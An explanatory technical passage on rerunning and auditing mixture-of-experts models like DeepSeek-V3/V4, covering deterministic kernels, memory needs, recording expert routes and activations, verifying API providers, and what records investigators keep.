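*DeepSeek-V4* describes a set of kernels (routines that run on a GPU) that give a token bit-for-bit the same output wherever it is in a batch. Attention software often divides a long text among several of the GPU's processors and adds up their results, which changes the order of additions. V4 has one kernel that handles a whole text on one processor, and another that uses several processors but adds in the same order as the first. For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's standard library with its own and mostly avoids splitting up sums.

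DeepSeek describes the cost in speed as minimal. Thinking Machines' less optimised kernels took 42 seconds for a test that normally took 26.

DeepSeek also designed the kernels to give matching results in training and serving. With the same weights, hardware and settings, DeepSeek should therefore be able to rerun a saved V4 prompt in a different batch and get the same route. The guarantee doesn't cover an outside host that runs the same weights with different kernels, GPUs or precision. Thinking Machines likewise warns that a new GPU or software version can change the results of an otherwise repeatable routine. Routing in V4's three hash-routed layers is an exception, because rounding can't affect which experts they use.

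The number of GPUs can also change a model's output. Operators often split each matrix of a large model across several GPUs, which compute partial sums and add them together. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, ran the dense model Qwen3-8B on one, two, four and eight GPUs. The outputs differed in all four setups, and accuracy on a maths competition varied by more than 4%. Batch-invariant kernels don't solve this because they don't fix the order in which the GPUs combine their sums. The researchers wrote kernels that fix this order, but tested them only on dense models.

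### The memory needed to run the model again

At 8 bits, each parameter takes one byte, so DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters need about 671 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Processing one token uses only about 37 GB of these parameters, but all of them have to stay in memory.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Weights at 8 bits | Weights at 16 bits | 80 GB GPUs needed to hold the 8-bit weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
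| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 671 GB | 1,342 GB | 9 |
| Dense model of equal active size | 37 billion | 37 GB | 74 GB | 1 |

A server with eight 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB of GPU memory, which is too little for V3, while the dense model fits on a single GPU. Both models also need memory for activations and the stored results of earlier tokens. A dense model with as many total parameters as V3 would need the same memory for its weights but would use about 18 times as many parameters per token.

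The cheaper ways to run V3 make an exact rerun harder. Keeping most experts in ordinary memory and running them on the CPU can change which experts the router selects, as it did for Gu and colleagues. Storing the weights at 4 bits instead of 8 would halve the memory they need, but it alters the weights, and Verma reports that such changes can also affect the router's selections.

### Recording routes and activations

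Two widely used serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, can record which experts process each token. SGLang can return the selected experts along with the generated tokens, according to *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for reinforcement learning. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) similarly describes reusing expert assignments from vLLM.

The SGLang record holds (tokens − 1) × layers × k four-byte integers. It omits the last token because the model generates that token but never processes it. For DeepSeek-V3 and a text of 600 tokens, including the prompt, the record takes 599 × 58 × 8 × 4 bytes, or 1.1 megabytes (MB). The table compares this with other records of the same text, at four bytes per router value and two per activation.

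| Record of 600 tokens in DeepSeek-V3 | Size |
|---|---:|
| Selected experts | 1.1 MB |
| Gate weights of the selected experts | 1.1 MB |
| Router scores of all 256 experts in each MoE layer | 36 MB |
| Residual stream after every layer | 524 MB |
| All feed-forward neurons that ran | 1.3 GB |

The routes and gate weights are small enough to save for individual answers. The full router scores, which show near-ties, take more space. Activations take far more, but an investigator can save them for just a few layers or recompute them later.

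PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks, lets researchers attach functions called hooks that copy a component's output while the model runs. Goodfire recorded activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, which shows that this is feasible even for a model with a trillion parameters. Individual experts' outputs can be harder to record, because fast serving software often runs a whole MoE layer as one kernel. A hook around that kernel would capture the sum of the experts' outputs but not each expert's contribution.

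One solution is to record the route in the fast program and replay it in a slower one that exposes every expert. Ma and colleagues did this for training with SGLang and Megatron, and it slowed training by only about 3%. But the replay isn't exact. *Router Drift Control* (2026) analyses a form of replay that fixes which experts run but recomputes their gate weights from the new router scores. An investigator who has also saved the original gate weights can check how far the replay has drifted.

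A record of which experts processed each token can have gaps if a server reuses stored calculations for the opening of a prompt, such as a long set of instructions. The routers chose routes for those tokens during an earlier request and don't run on them again. Ma and colleagues suggest storing the routes with the calculations.

### What an API hides

Most people use large models through an API, which returns text and sometimes the probabilities of a few likely tokens. It normally doesn't reveal the selected experts, gate weights, activations, batch size or number of GPUs. If the weights are public, an investigator can run a separate copy, but it may route tokens to different experts than the model did on the provider's server.

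An investigator can at least test whether the provider served the model it advertised. *DiFR* (2025) presents a method that recomputes the provider's answer and, at temperature 0, checks whether each token was the most likely one. At higher temperatures, the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the investigator also needs the provider's sampling procedure and random seed. A dishonest provider could pass the temperature-0 test by serving the right model only at that setting. If the weights are secret, users can't run the test, though the provider can.

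### The record to keep

A useful record starts before the model runs, because nobody can recover the batch or the route from the text afterwards. Each item supports different claims:

| Item | What an investigator can claim with it |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the weights | The rerun uses the model that gave the answer, rather than an earlier or later version. |
| Numerical precision | The rerun stores and rounds numbers in the same way. |
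| Software versions, GPU type and number, batch settings and any limit on tokens per expert | The rerun should match exactly, or only approximately. |
| Full prompt as tokens, including any system instructions | Attribution scores refer to the input the model received. |
| Sampled tokens, temperature and random seed | A surprising word was the model's first choice, or an unlikely random pick. |
| Selected experts | These routed experts processed the token and the others didn't, and a frozen-route test uses the original selection. |
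| Gate weights | The model gave each expert's output this much weight. Together with recomputed expert outputs, they give approximate direct shares. |

A model's name doesn't precisely identify its weights. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that after a single reinforcement learning update, about 10% of the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base used for the same text were different.

Retraining can't replace lost weights. Xin trained a small MoE model repeatedly with the same data and random seed, changing only how the work was divided among processes. The finished models were equally good, but on average 92% of their routing decisions differed from the original's. Their predictions differed from the original's 80% as much as the predictions of a model trained with a new seed did. For a dense model with the same number of active parameters, that figure was 12% at 32-bit precision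 and 58% at 16-bit. A description of a particular expert therefore applies only to the weights on which it was tested.

If the weights and tokens were saved but the record of which experts ran was not, an investigator can run the saved tokens through the model several times, with different batch sizes and numbers of GPUs. An expert that runs for a given token every time probably ran for it in the original too. If an expert runs for that token in only some of the reruns, an explanation of the original answer shouldn't depend on it.
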